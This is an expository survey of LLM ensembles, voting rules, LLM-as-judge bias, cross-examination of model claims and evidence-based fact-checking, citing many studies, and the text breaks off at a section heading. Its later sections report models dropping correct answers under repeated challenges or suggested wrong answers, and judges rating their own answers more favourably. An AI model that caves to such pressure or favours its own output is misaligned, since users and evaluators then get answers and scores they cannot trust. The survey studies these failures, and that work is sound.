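Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree if each spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models are each 80 percent accurate on four-option questions. By chance, they would agree on 65.3 percent of questions (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3). If they actually agree on 80 percent, κ is 0.42. For two models that are each 50 percent accurate, chance agreement is only 33.3 percent, so the same 80 percent agreement gives a κ of 0.70. The full version of κ uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. If a provider doesn't reveal them, an evaluator can give the chosen answer a probability of one.

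Goel and colleagues used this score to compare 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this, because similarity rose only slightly on harder questions.

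The evidence that it helps to choose models from different developers is less consistent. In Kohli's panel, the correlation between two models was only 0.047 higher when they came from the same developer. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different developers, and the highest correlation was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the effective number fell from 2.18 to 1.93. Choosing models from different developers rules out the obvious duplicates, but it is weak evidence that two strong models will fail on different questions.

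### Votes against the best single model

A recent test on law shows the effect with newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 four-option questions written and checked by people with legal training. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5 percent, while a majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

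Manrique and colleagues blame the vote's poor result on correlated errors, but unequal accuracy also played a part. The 15 models ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent accuracy, averaging about 75, and their votes counted equally. If their errors had been independent, the vote would still have been right about 98 percent of the time. Correlation explains most of the gap between that figure and the actual 84 percent, but a vote among only the four models above 85 percent might have come closer to the best model's accuracy.

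At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 percent of the questions. If 15 people guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7 percent of the time. The figure is therefore weak evidence for Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that the models collectively know the answers and that voting fails to bring them out. It would be stronger evidence if it came from a team of two or three models.

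All the models got the same five questions wrong. Some of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the prompt didn't include, and one depended on a recent court ruling. Adding more models to the vote couldn't help with those questions unless the new models had the missing text.

The same pattern appears in tests of models as judges. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models that decide whether an answer is correct and formed every possible three-member jury from the top five. The table shows its best jury and Kohli's four tests, in the last of which the judges chose the better of two responses.

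| Test | Voters | Majority vote (%) | Best single model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, sentence pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 72.0 | 71.8 |
| Kohli, sentence pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 77.7 | 84.2 |
| Kohli, most plausible explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 88.7 | 91.2 |
| Kohli, better of two responses (RewardBench) | 9 | 92.7 | 95.5 |
| *SLMJury*, best of ten juries | 3 | 89.6 | 89.55 |
| Manrique and colleagues, Colombian law | 15 | 84.3 | 90.5 |

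The last column somewhat overstates the case for using a single model, because the best model was picked after the answers were known. Someone without labelled questions might pick a weaker one, and in Colombian law the vote scored almost ten points higher than the average member. Voting is a reasonable hedge for a builder who can't tell which model is best, but the case for a large panel is weak once there are enough labelled questions to find out.

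More sophisticated ways of combining the judges' votes help little. Kohli tried weighting the judges by accuracy, and also tried a standard method for estimating each judge's pattern of errors. The best stable method closed at most 11 percent of the gap between how these judges perform and how independent judges would.

### How many voters should have to agree

Majority vote is only one possible rule. If accepting a false claim is worse than rejecting a true one, a system can instead accept a claim only when every checker approves it.

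The same three models, each 80 percent accurate, can also be used to check claims. If their errors are independent, accepting a claim only when all three approve it lets through 0.8 percent of false claims and rejects 48.8 percent of true ones, while a majority vote makes each mistake 10.4 percent of the time. If the models instead fail together on 15 percent of claims, both true and false, unanimity lets through 15.0 percent of false claims, barely fewer than the 15.8 percent under a majority vote, and still rejects 29.1 percent of true ones. With independent errors, unanimity is the better rule if accepting all false claims would do more than four times as much harm as rejecting all true ones, but with the shared errors it would have to do more than 16 times as much.

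Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, tested how much this matters. They had 28 models cast 174,384 votes to approve or reject items in four tasks: checking a claim against evidence, checking solutions to mathematical problems, reviewing code and spotting common misconceptions. They used half of the items to estimate the models' error rates and the correlations between their errors, separately for good and bad items. They then chose the number of approvals that each committee should require, and measured the results on the other half.

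Their measure of loss is the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, with the second weighted by how common and how harmful bad items are. Averaged over several weights and multiplied by 100, the loss was 60.25 for a majority vote. It fell to 52.50 when they chose the threshold to suit the weight but assumed independent errors, and to 50.77 when they used the measured correlations instead. About four-fifths of the improvement therefore came from suiting the threshold to the weight, which requires only each model's rates of false approval and false rejection. Using the correlations changed the chosen threshold in 41 percent of cases, but the further gain was small.

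Li and Hai also calculate what an unlimited majority could achieve. They imagine that each model gives every item a hidden score, made of one part that all models share and one part of its own, and errs when the score passes a cutoff. With models that are 80 percent accurate and hidden scores correlated at 0.6, about the average they measured between open models of different families, even an unlimited majority would be wrong 14 percent of the time. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) derives the same limit and notes that the gain from voting disappears as the correlation reaches one. (Correlations between hidden scores are higher than those between the errors themselves, so they shouldn't go into the formula for effective voters.)

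### A varied team or repeated samples of the best model

Copies of one model share the same gaps. When Li and Hai sampled one model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7, the median correlation between its hidden scores was 1.00, and taking the majority of three samples reduced the loss by only 0.001 on average. A second vote from the same model therefore adds almost nothing to an approve-or-reject decision.

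Written answers give samples more room to differ. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) introduced the layered design described earlier, but it usually combined different models instead of copies of one. The aggregator, which merges the drafts, can take a fact from one draft and the structure from another. It may also remove an error that most of the drafts contain, which a vote can't do.

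In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the gains came from mixing models. They replaced the six different models with six samples from the best one and called this Self-MoA. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a GPT-4-based judge compares answers with reference answers, Self-MoA won 65.7 percent of comparisons and the mixed team won 59.1 percent. The best model alone won 53.1 percent, and each of the other five won between 25.4 and 43.9 percent, so using them for variety gave the aggregator much worse drafts.

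A regression separated the effect of the members' average accuracy on a team's score from the effect of the diversity of their answers. It used about 70 teams for each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about code. The teams varied in their members and in temperature. Accuracy and diversity both helped on every benchmark, but accuracy helped more. In mathematics, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy added 4.7 points to a team's score, and the same increase in diversity added 2.8. In reasoning about code, the figures were 4.5 and 1.4.

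This suggests that mixing models should help when the candidates are about equally good, but there is little evidence for this. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B score within 0.3 points of each other on the general-knowledge test. Combining three drafts from each scored 70.7 percent, while six drafts from Llama scored 71.3 and six from Qwen scored 69.0. In another test, however, Li and colleagues merged 30 samples of Qwen and then added Llama, which raised accuracy by around 2 percent. Adding a model about five points weaker than Qwen lowered it by more than 1.5 percent.

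Mixing models looked somewhat better when the type of question wasn't known in advance. Li and colleagues combined the three benchmarks, each of which had a different specialist model that did best on it. The best mixed team scored 60.0 percent, compared with 59.7 for six samples of the best all-round model. When the system knew which benchmark a question came from and used six samples of the right specialist, it scored 62.7, a gain of 3.0 points over the all-round model, compared with 0.3 from mixing.

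These models are small or fairly old, and the comparisons select the best model using results from the same benchmarks. For writing and other open-ended work, it is still sensible to try repeated samples of the strongest model first. A second model is worth adding only if it is nearly as good and makes different mistakes.

### Judges that favour familiar answers

A model's own mistakes affect how it judges other models' answers. Kim and colleagues simulated this by using one model's answers as the answer key. Whenever the judge and the model under test chose the same wrong option, the judge counted it as correct. Each judge therefore overrated models that were less accurate than itself, often most strongly those from its own developer. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had got wrong itself.

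Goel and colleagues had nine models read free-text answers from 39 models to MMLU-Pro questions and decide, without a reference solution, whether each was correct. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions, by 51 to 41 percent. Across all pairs, judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the answering model's similarity to the judge.

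Much of that correlation arises because models that are more often right are also more similar to good judges. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and remained statistically significant for all nine judges. This doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores because, as Goel and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has yet made a model less similar to a judge without changing its abilities.

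The extreme case is a model that judges its own text. Researchers call a model's bias towards its own text self-preference. This bias is easy to overestimate, because a strong model's answers may be the best ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore subtracts a trusted score for each answer from the score that the model gives itself. A judge may also choose its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it, so *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) tests whether it chooses that answer more often than a similarly wrong one by an equally capable model.

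Researchers who have made such corrections find that the size of the bias varies a lot between models. On the ArenaHard benchmark, *UDA* (2025) reports that models rated their own answers anywhere from 38 percent lower to 90 percent higher than other judges did. In medicine, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. The bias was no weaker without a scoring rubric. Telling the judges which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8 percent, so hiding the names, a common precaution, does little.

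This is probably because a judge can favour text that resembles its own without seeing a name. Some researchers suspect that judges prefer text to which they assign a high probability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) records those probabilities to measure how much they explain a preference within a model family. If they explain much of it, removing names and signatures won't eliminate the preference.

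A system that chooses among drafts should therefore use a judge that wrote none of them, preferably one whose errors differ from the writers'. The same problem can arise when a [fact-checking](#) judge shares errors with the models whose arguments it judges. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and writer against known answers, because a judge may assess one model's output accurately and another's too leniently.

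### Selecting from a labelled sample

Choosing the models starts with questions from the intended task whose correct answers are known. Kohli's estimates of the effective number stabilized at about 200 questions, but the models in that test were wrong about a third of the time. A model that is wrong on 5 percent of questions makes only ten errors in 200, too few to compare with another model's errors, so it needs a larger or harder sample.

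Every candidate should answer every question with the documents and tools it will have when deployed. It helps to record each answer as well as whether it was right, because two wrong answers reveal a disagreement only if they differ. The strongest candidate should answer several times, so that its repeated samples can be compared with the mixed teams.

The next step is to count joint failures. Suppose model A is right on 800 of 1,000 questions and needs a checker that answers each question on its own and flags disagreements. Checker B is 80 percent accurate and shares errors with A as in the first example of this section. Checker C is 75 percent accurate, but its errors are independent of A's. To keep the count simple, assume that when both models are wrong, they give the same answer.

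| | Checker B | Checker C |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 75% |
| A's 200 errors that it flags | 47 | 150 |
| A's 800 right answers that it flags | 47 | 200 |
| Share of A's errors caught (recall) | 24% | 75% |
| Share of flags that are real errors (precision) | 50% | 43% |

C is less accurate than B, but it catches three times as many errors and raises 350 flags instead of 94. Comparing the models' accuracies would not reveal these differences. B may still be the better choice if a person has to review each flag and missed errors do little harm.

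The recorded answers are enough to replay a vote for every possible team and threshold without calling a model again, so a vote doesn't require relying on pairwise correlations. The results should be compared with those of the best single model and of repeated samples at the same budget. When candidates are close, it helps to compare them on each type of question separately. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), which builds its table of error correlations from a labelled set in this way, distinguishes judges that fail together everywhere from judges that do so only on a vulnerable subgroup. A team could look nearly independent on average and still fail together on, say, questions about acquisitions.

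Ten candidates make 120 teams of three, so it is best to choose the team and the threshold on half of the questions and test both on the other half, as Li and Hai did with their thresholds. The count needs repeating when a provider replaces one of the models, because the new version may fail on different questions. If every good candidate fails on the same questions, the remaining option is to give one of them a source or tool the others lack.

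## Cross-examining a model's claim

When two models give different answers, the disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. Cross-examination gathers more evidence by questioning the model that made the claim. Cohen and colleagues took the idea from the courtroom, where a witness whose answers conflict must have been wrong at least once. They assume that a false claim contradicts the model's other statements more often than a true one does. If so, an examiner can find errors without labelled examples or access to the model's internals.

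### The procedure step by step

First, the examinee has to state its answer as a claim. If the test item is a sentence with a gap, the completed sentence is the claim. If the item is a question, the examinee is prompted to give the examiner a full statement instead of just a name or date.

The next prompt gives the examiner the claim and its task. It told GPT-3 to imagine proving the claim wrong, while it told ChatGPT to verify the claim with short background questions and keep asking until it was sure. The software passes the examiner's questions to the examinee, which still has its own claim in its context. It then shows the examiner the answers and asks whether it has any follow-up questions. If the examiner says yes, another prompt asks for them, and the cycle repeats until the examiner says no or reaches the five-turn limit.

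Finally, the examiner reads the claim and the transcript and must conclude that the claim is either correct or incorrect. The software searches the reply for those words and a few equivalents, such as "true" or "is not correct". If it finds none, it counts the claim as rejected.

The example in the first version of the paper starts from the false claim that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner first asks who the Greek god of marriage is, what Zeus's wife was called, whether Hera had anything to do with marriage, and whether any other gods or goddesses did. This time the examinee names Hymenaeus as the god of marriage. It describes Hera as Zeus's wife and the goddess of marriage, childbirth and family, and says that Aphrodite, Eros and Harmonia were also connected with marriage. The examiner asks one follow-up question, about the role of Hymenaeus, and the examinee confirms that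 he is the god of marriage. The examiner then rejects the claim, explaining that Hymenaeus is the god of marriage and Hera the goddess.

The first question alone would have exposed this error, because it just repeats the question that the claim answers. Cohen and colleagues read 96 examinations by hand, half of them failures, and found that examiners restated the claim as a question in about 60 percent of them and reworded an earlier question in about half.

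Besides repeating a question, an examiner can ask about something that must be true if the claim is. To check the claim that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, the examiner asked whether he is known for directing any films. Such questions appeared in 70 percent of GPT-3's correct detections and 87.5 percent of ChatGPT's. An examiner can also split a claim into steps. To check that Edmund is the second oldest of the Pevensie children in C. S. Lewis's novel, the examiner asked for their birth order, then their ages, then who comes second. ChatGPT split claims this way in about 75 percent of its examinations and GPT-3 in only 10 percent, which may be why ChatGPT was the better examiner.

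### Results on models from 2023

Cohen and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. LAMA turns simple facts into fill-in-the-blank sentences, and PopQA turns them into questions, many about rare subjects. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, and Natural Questions contains queries from real users. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) and GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) each examined themselves. ChatGPT also examined LLaMA-7B, a small open model that did not work well as an examiner. In the three-run version, the software runs the examination three times and rejects the claim if at least two verdicts go against it. The table gives the results for ChatGPT examining itself, in percent. Precision and recall are for detecting false claims.

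| Dataset | False claims | Precision, one run | Recall, one run | F1, one run | Precision, three runs | Recall, three runs | F1, three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1 | 85.1 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 86.6 | 75.8 | 80.8 |
| TriviaQA | 22.8 | 82.8 | 71.6 | 76.8 | 84.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Natural Questions | 46.7 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 74.7 | 82.3 | 76.1 | 79.1 |
| PopQA | 54.4 | 83.6 | 77.1 | 80.2 | 87.0 | 84.0 | 85.5 |

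The F1 scores follow from the precision and recall in each row. For one run on Natural Questions, the paper prints 77.7, which doesn't match the precision and recall it reports. With three runs, F1 ranged from 76.4 to 79.3 when GPT-3 examined itself and from 78.1 to 82.5 when ChatGPT examined LLaMA.

The baselines took much less computation but mostly performed much worse. Asking ChatGPT once whether it was sure caught 18 to 36 percent of its false claims, with a precision (the share of flagged claims that were false) of 78 to 85 percent. Telling it to answer "I don't know" when unsure caught 52 to 67 percent, with a precision of 49 to 70 percent. For GPT-3, the researchers could also multiply the probabilities of the answer's tokens and reject claims below a tuned threshold. This caught 70 to 86 percent of false claims, with a precision of 39 to 61 percent.

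F1 can overstate how good a checker is when most claims are false. LLaMA got 75.1 percent of the PopQA questions wrong, so a rule that rejected every claim would have a precision of 75.1 percent, a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 85.8. Three cross-examinations had a lower F1, 82.5, but the examiner was more useful than that rule because it accepted some claims and 88.3 percent of its rejections were right.

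The methods also used very different numbers of model calls. ChatGPT asked itself seven questions on average, which implies roughly 10 to 14 calls per examination, depending on whether the examinee answers questions one at a time or in batches. Three runs therefore take 30 to 40 calls, while "are you sure?" takes one extra call. A fairer baseline would ask the model the original question 30 to 40 times and measure how often the answer changes.

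ChatGPT failed to reach a clear verdict in 14.8 percent of its examinations of itself, and the default rule counts an unclear verdict as a rejection. ChatGPT rejected about a third of all claims in a single run, so if these figures cover the same runs, nearly half of its rejections came from the default rule. Most of those were probably right, because true claims rejected for any reason made up at most 7 percent of the total. An unclear verdict is itself a warning sign, and a builder should record it separately from a finding that the claim is wrong.

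### What the follow-up questions add

Cohen and colleagues also ran the method without follow-up questions and report a large loss. For GPT-3 on Natural Questions, they say that F1 fell from 78 to 68.3. But 78 is the score of the three-run version, and a single run with follow-up questions scored only 68.5. These are GPT-3's F1 scores on all four datasets:

| Version | LAMA | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
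|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without follow-ups | 73.7 | 71.1 | 68.3 | 68.3 |
| One run with follow-ups | 74.1 | 72.1 | 68.5 | 72.2 |
| Three runs with follow-ups | 79.3 | 77.2 | 78.0 | 76.4 |

Leaving out the follow-up questions lowered the score by 0.2 to 3.9 points compared with one full run. Without the follow-ups, GPT-3 caught slightly more false claims on every dataset except PopQA. When ChatGPT examined LLaMA, its score fell by 0.6 to 1.7 points without the follow-ups.

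The paper doesn't say which version the researchers tested without follow-up questions. The result appears directly below the three-run version in their table, which suggests they used that one. However, the three runs differ only because the software samples the follow-ups at random, so without them the runs should be nearly identical and a vote would achieve nothing. On either reading, the version without follow-ups also loses the benefit of voting, so comparing it with 78 can't show what the follow-ups contribute. They may matter mainly because they make the runs differ, and randomly sampling the opening questions might do that just as well. A builder could reasonably start with one round of questions and add more only if they help on the intended task.

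The study also lacks a more basic control, in which the examiner judges each claim before asking any questions, so some of its verdicts may not depend on the questioning at all. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the examiner uses the examination when it decides.

### False answers that support one another

The method's main weakness is that it can miss a false claim that fits everything else the model writes about the subject. In the sample of 96 examinations, the examinee gave at least one wrong intermediate answer in about 80 percent of those where the examiner accepted a false claim, compared with about half of those where the examiner caught one. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the model has learned a set of false facts that agree with each other, so the examiner finds no contradiction. The 80 percent figure is rough because the sample contained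 only 48 failures, including true claims that the examiner rejected.

One of the paper's examples of failure concerns the claim that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six. Under examination, ChatGPT described a solid with eight triangular faces, 12 edges and eight corners, and the examiner accepted the claim. These answers contradict each other, because by Euler's formula the corners of such a solid minus its edges plus its faces must equal two, and 8 − 12 + 8 equals four. An examiner that is better at mathematics might have caught this error from the transcript, so not every failure from 2023 shows a limit of the method.

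The researchers also prompted the models to write wrong answers on purpose. In a single run, ChatGPT rejected 84 to 98 percent of its deliberately false claims, compared with 71 to 77 percent of the false claims it made when asked for the right answer. Some of the deliberate errors were absurd, such as placing Fontenay in Antarctica, but the gap is still what we would expect if cross-examination works best when the examinee can produce the right answer elsewhere. Testing an examiner on obvious falsehoods will therefore overstate how many real errors it catches.

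A contradiction can also lead the examiner to reject a true claim. GPT-3 correctly claimed that Cristiano Ronaldo joined Manchester United in 2003. When the examiner asked which club he joined that year, GPT-3 contradicted its claim by wrongly naming Sporting CP, the club he left. The examiner asked for proof, GPT-3 cited official documents from the club, and the examiner rejected the original claim.

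The same example shows why requests for evidence are of little use here. Examiners made them in about 30 percent of the sampled examinations, but an examinee without search can only write something that looks like evidence. A correct verdict also doesn't mean that the transcript is reliable. ChatGPT rightly accepted its own claim that Lee Daniels produced *Precious*, but only after an answer that wrongly said he had won the 2010 Oscar for Best Picture, which went to *The Hurt Locker*.

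### How far to trust a rejection

In the best case in the table, three examinations on PopQA, the examiner had a recall of 84 percent and a precision of 87 percent. Of 1,000 such claims, 544 are false. The examiner rejects about 525 claims, including 457 of the false ones. It therefore wrongly rejects 68 of the 456 true claims, a false-alarm rate of 15 percent.

If a better model makes 1,000 claims and only 50 are false, an examiner with the same recall and false-alarm rate will have lower precision, as in the earlier example of company accounts.

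| | 544 false claims | 50 false claims |
|---|---|---|
| False claims rejected | 457 | 42 |
| True claims rejected | 68 | 142 |
| Share of rejections that are right (precision) | 87% | 23% |
| Share of accepted claims that are false | 18% | 1% |

More than three quarters of the rejections are now mistakes, but only 1 percent of the accepted claims are false, down from 5 percent before the check. Deleting every rejected claim would remove 142 true statements along with 42 false ones, so it makes more sense to send rejected claims to a slower, more reliable check.

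If q is the share of claims that are false, R the recall and a the false-alarm rate, then

precision = qR / (qR + (1 − q)a).

Precision falls below one half when q is less than a/(a + R), which at these rates means that fewer than about 15 percent of the claims are false.

Both rates vary with the task and the model. On LAMA, where ChatGPT was right more often, the same three-run examiner rejected only 2.8 percent of true claims and caught 75.8 percent of false ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 claims were false, precision would be about 59 percent. A system with 59 percent precision would need a quite different design from one with 23 percent, so builders need to measure the false-alarm rate on true claims from the model they will use.

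### Other checks without outside evidence

Several other methods look for inconsistency by repeating the question instead of asking new ones. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) samples further responses from a model and checks whether they are consistent with the original. It can flag individual sentences in a long passage, and it doesn't need the model's token probabilities.

Semantic entropy turns the same idea into a number. The software samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates

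H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of the samples in each group. If five answers about CorpX's revenue are 412, 437, 412, 398 and 412, the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and H is about 0.95 with natural logarithms. If all five answers are 437, H is zero, even though the answer is wrong.

Chain-of-verification, which researchers at Meta introduced in 2023, is closer to cross-examination. The model drafts an answer, writes questions to check it, answers them and revises the draft. In one version, it answers the questions without seeing the draft, so it can't copy a mistake from it. The examinee in Cohen and colleagues' procedure can see its claim while answering, so it could repeat a mistake in this way.

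All these methods struggle when a model repeats its mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call a model's most probable answer a self-consistent error if it is wrong and 15 random samples all agree with it in meaning. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a right one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy scored 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether its answer is true was a somewhat better detector of self-consistent errors, at 0.53 to 0.75, but a worse one of the others.

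Semantic entropy necessarily misses these errors, because the researchers selected ones with zero semantic entropy. How much this matters in practice depends on how common such errors are, and Tan and colleagues found that larger models don't make fewer of them. From small Qwen and Llama models to those with 70 billion parameters or more, the number of inconsistent errors fell sharply, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. A better model will therefore make fewer errors, but a consistency check will miss a larger share of them. Tan and colleagues credit *SAC3* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) with pointing out earlier that consistency checks miss such errors.

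*The Detectability Gap* (Darshan, A and colleagues, 2026), a later study, used a looser definition. It took three answers per question from each of four small models, looked at the questions on which none was right, and counted an error as repeated if at least two of the three answers matched. One model, asked which sport Masahito Noto plays, answered baseball three times, though he is a footballer. Repeated errors made up 16 to 77 percent of the errors, depending on the model and dataset. Darshan and colleagues warn that sorting errors by agreement and then showing that agreement fails to detect one group is partly circular. They therefore kept the groups but measured how much the wording and meaning of the full responses varied. The repeated errors were still harder to detect than the others in all 12 combinations of model and dataset.

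A second model can help because it may not repeat the first model's mistake. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6 percent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. This result comes from one pair of models, and the second is much larger, so it doesn't guarantee that a second model will avoid the shared errors described in the previous section.

The second model doesn't even have to write anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the question and the first model's answer, and recorded the probability it gave to each token of that answer. Their main score, cross-model perplexity, is

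exp(−(1/T) Σ log pₜ),

where T is the number of tokens in the answer and pₜ is the second model's probability for token t. If an answer has two tokens and the second model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the score is about 1.2. With probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10, which suggests an error.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, this score had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. But when Qwen2.5-7B read Llama-3-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the score's AUROC was 0.77, compared with 0.89 for Llama's own perplexity. All the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer. Gorbett and Jana also report that it works better to have the second model answer the question itself and compare the two answers, though this takes at least ten times as much computation. A builder whose provider doesn't reveal token probabilities would have to use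 this second method anyway.

Cohen and colleagues did not compare cross-examination with repeated sampling or with a second model's answer, so both are worth trying before using cross-examination.

### Answers that change under questioning

A change of answer is useful evidence only if the model changes wrong answers more often than right ones, and many models abandon right answers when challenged. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) gave nine reasoning models multiple-choice questions. Whenever a model answered correctly, they sent it eight challenges in random order, ranging from "Are you sure?" to insults and claims of expertise. GPT-OSS-120B abandoned 5 percent of its correct answers at least once, DeepSeek-R1 abandoned 40 percent, and Claude 4.5 abandoned 52 percent. The models often returned to the right answer a few turns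 later, so the result of a check can depend on when the questioning stops.

Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective challenges for every model. A plain "Are you sure?" hardly affected GPT-OSS but moderately affected DeepSeek-R1. The models' confidence barely predicted which answers were correct (AUROC 0.57).

This experiment challenged only correct answers, so it couldn't show whether the same pressure would lead models to correct wrong ones. *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025) measured the net effect on accuracy for a small model, GPT-4.1-nano. Repeating "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy from 31.6 to 26.8 percent at the worst point, and repeating "You are wrong" lowered it from 31.5 to 19.1 percent.

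In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) separated the two kinds of change by suggesting a wrong option when a model had answered correctly and the right option when it hadn't. The table shows how often some of the models changed their answers, in percent.

| Model | Leaves a right answer after a wrong suggestion | Corrects a wrong answer after a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.9 | 31.6 |
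| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.7 | 59.0 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 79.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 47.6 | 99.8 |
| Gemma3-4B | 49.9 | 35.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 100 | 100 |

SmolLM3-3B accepted every suggestion, so its agreement with an examiner's proposed answer would be no evidence that the answer was right. Gemma3-4B was more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Telling Gemma that an authority disagreed raised its failure rate by 36.5 points more than expressing doubt did, but the type of challenge made almost no difference for Qwen3-4B.

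These experiments used pressure and suggestions, whereas most cross-examination questions just ask for facts, so the results don't show that neutral questions would cause as many reversals. But an examiner that asks "Wasn't it Hymenaeus?" is making a suggestion, and repeatedly returning to the same point may have a similar effect to asking "Are you sure?". None of these studies repeated the 2023 procedure, so they also don't show how well newer models would do as examiners.

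*The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that when strong reasoning models give in to pushback, the most common pattern is that their written reasoning stays correct but their final answer changes to a wrong one. An examiner given only the answers would record a contradiction and might reject the original claim, even though the examinee's reasoning still supports it.

### Setting up an examination

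Some of these problems are easy to avoid. The software can put each question to a fresh copy of the examinee that sees neither the claim nor the earlier answers, so the copy has no earlier answer to defend and no challenge to give in to. Each question needs to make sense on its own, like "What were CorpX's revenues in the previous year?" rather than "What was it the year before?" The examiner's instructions should require open questions that don't propose an answer.

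It also helps to have the examiner answer the original question before it sees the claim, and to record a first verdict before any questioning. A builder can then use a labelled sample to check whether the examination improves on the examiner's own knowledge. The final verdict should allow "undecided", and the builder should count how many true and false claims receive it. The builder can also use the sample to test whether answering the original question repeatedly, with the same number of tokens, would have caught as many errors.

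Even a careful examination can't supply a fact that the models lack. In the CorpX example, one of them needs the audited accounts to find the error.

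## Checking a claim against evidence with several roles

A checker that can read sources can reject a false claim even if the claim agrees with everything else the model says. In the CorpX example, a checker with the audited accounts will see the figure of $412 million, even if the examinee's other answers fit $437 million.

This checker has to find the right document, work out what it says about the claim, and decide whether that is enough for a verdict. It can fail at each step. *Debating Truth* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that rejected the claim that 52 percent of Nigeria's current population lives in urban areas, relying on a source that gave 36 percent for 2008. The system had also found a newer source that supported the claim, so a longer search would not have prevented the mistake.

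They also measured how much accuracy depends on the search. GPT-4o judged 500 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had already investigated. The possible verdicts are supported, refuted, not enough evidence and conflicting evidence. GPT-4o got 64.2 percent right with the evidence the fact-checkers had used, 52.2 percent with evidence from a search program and 34.4 percent with none. Imperfect search therefore lowered its accuracy by 12 percentage points, but it misjudged more than a third of the claims even with the fact-checkers' evidence. About three in five claims in AVeriTeC are refuted, so a program that always answers "refuted" would have been right more often than GPT-4o with search.

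### One hearing of the Tribunal

In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) studied how models read evidence and decide on a verdict, without having them search for the evidence. For each AVeriTeC claim, they prepared a packet of short passages, usually eight. Some were the annotators' own notes on the claim, and the rest were notes on other claims about related topics. A single judge reads the packet and returns one of the four verdicts. Their procedure with several roles, the Tribunal, reads the same packet in steps.

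One claim to be checked was that tourism forms 24 percent of Kenya's GDP. Three passages in its packet of evidence put the share at 10, 10.9 and 8.2 percent. One model call, the Advocate, reads the packet and proposes findings, each with a quotation and a statement that it supports or refutes the claim. A second call, the Challenger, reads the same packet without the Advocate's reply and looks for counter-evidence and missing qualifications. In this case, both quoted the three figures as refuting the claim.

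Ordinary code then compares each quotation with the passage it cites, so an invented quotation fails. Next, an auditor reads the claim, the passages and the quotations, and states what each quotation establishes. The software hides from the auditor who proposed each quotation and what it was supposed to prove. Pavlíček and colleagues do this because earlier research found that a score in a judge's context shifts its verdict towards that score, even when the prompt tells the judge to ignore it. In this case, the auditor agreed that the figures refute the claim.

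Code admits a finding only if the auditor's reading matches the proposed one and no further rule blocks it. The verdict is "refuted" if at least one admitted finding contradicts the claim and none supports it, and "supported" in the opposite case. It is "conflicting" if admitted findings fall on both sides and nothing in the evidence resolves the disagreement. A verdict reached this way, together with its quotations, is called a certificate. If the code admits no finding, the Tribunal abstains. A last model call writes an explanation but can't change the outcome.

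The Kenya hearing ended in an abstention. The auditor had noted that the figures covered 2017 to 2020, and a rule allows numbers to be compared only if the claim itself states the period, which this claim does not. Three single judges had correctly refuted the claim, but all six versions of the Tribunal abstained.

### The test on 300 claims

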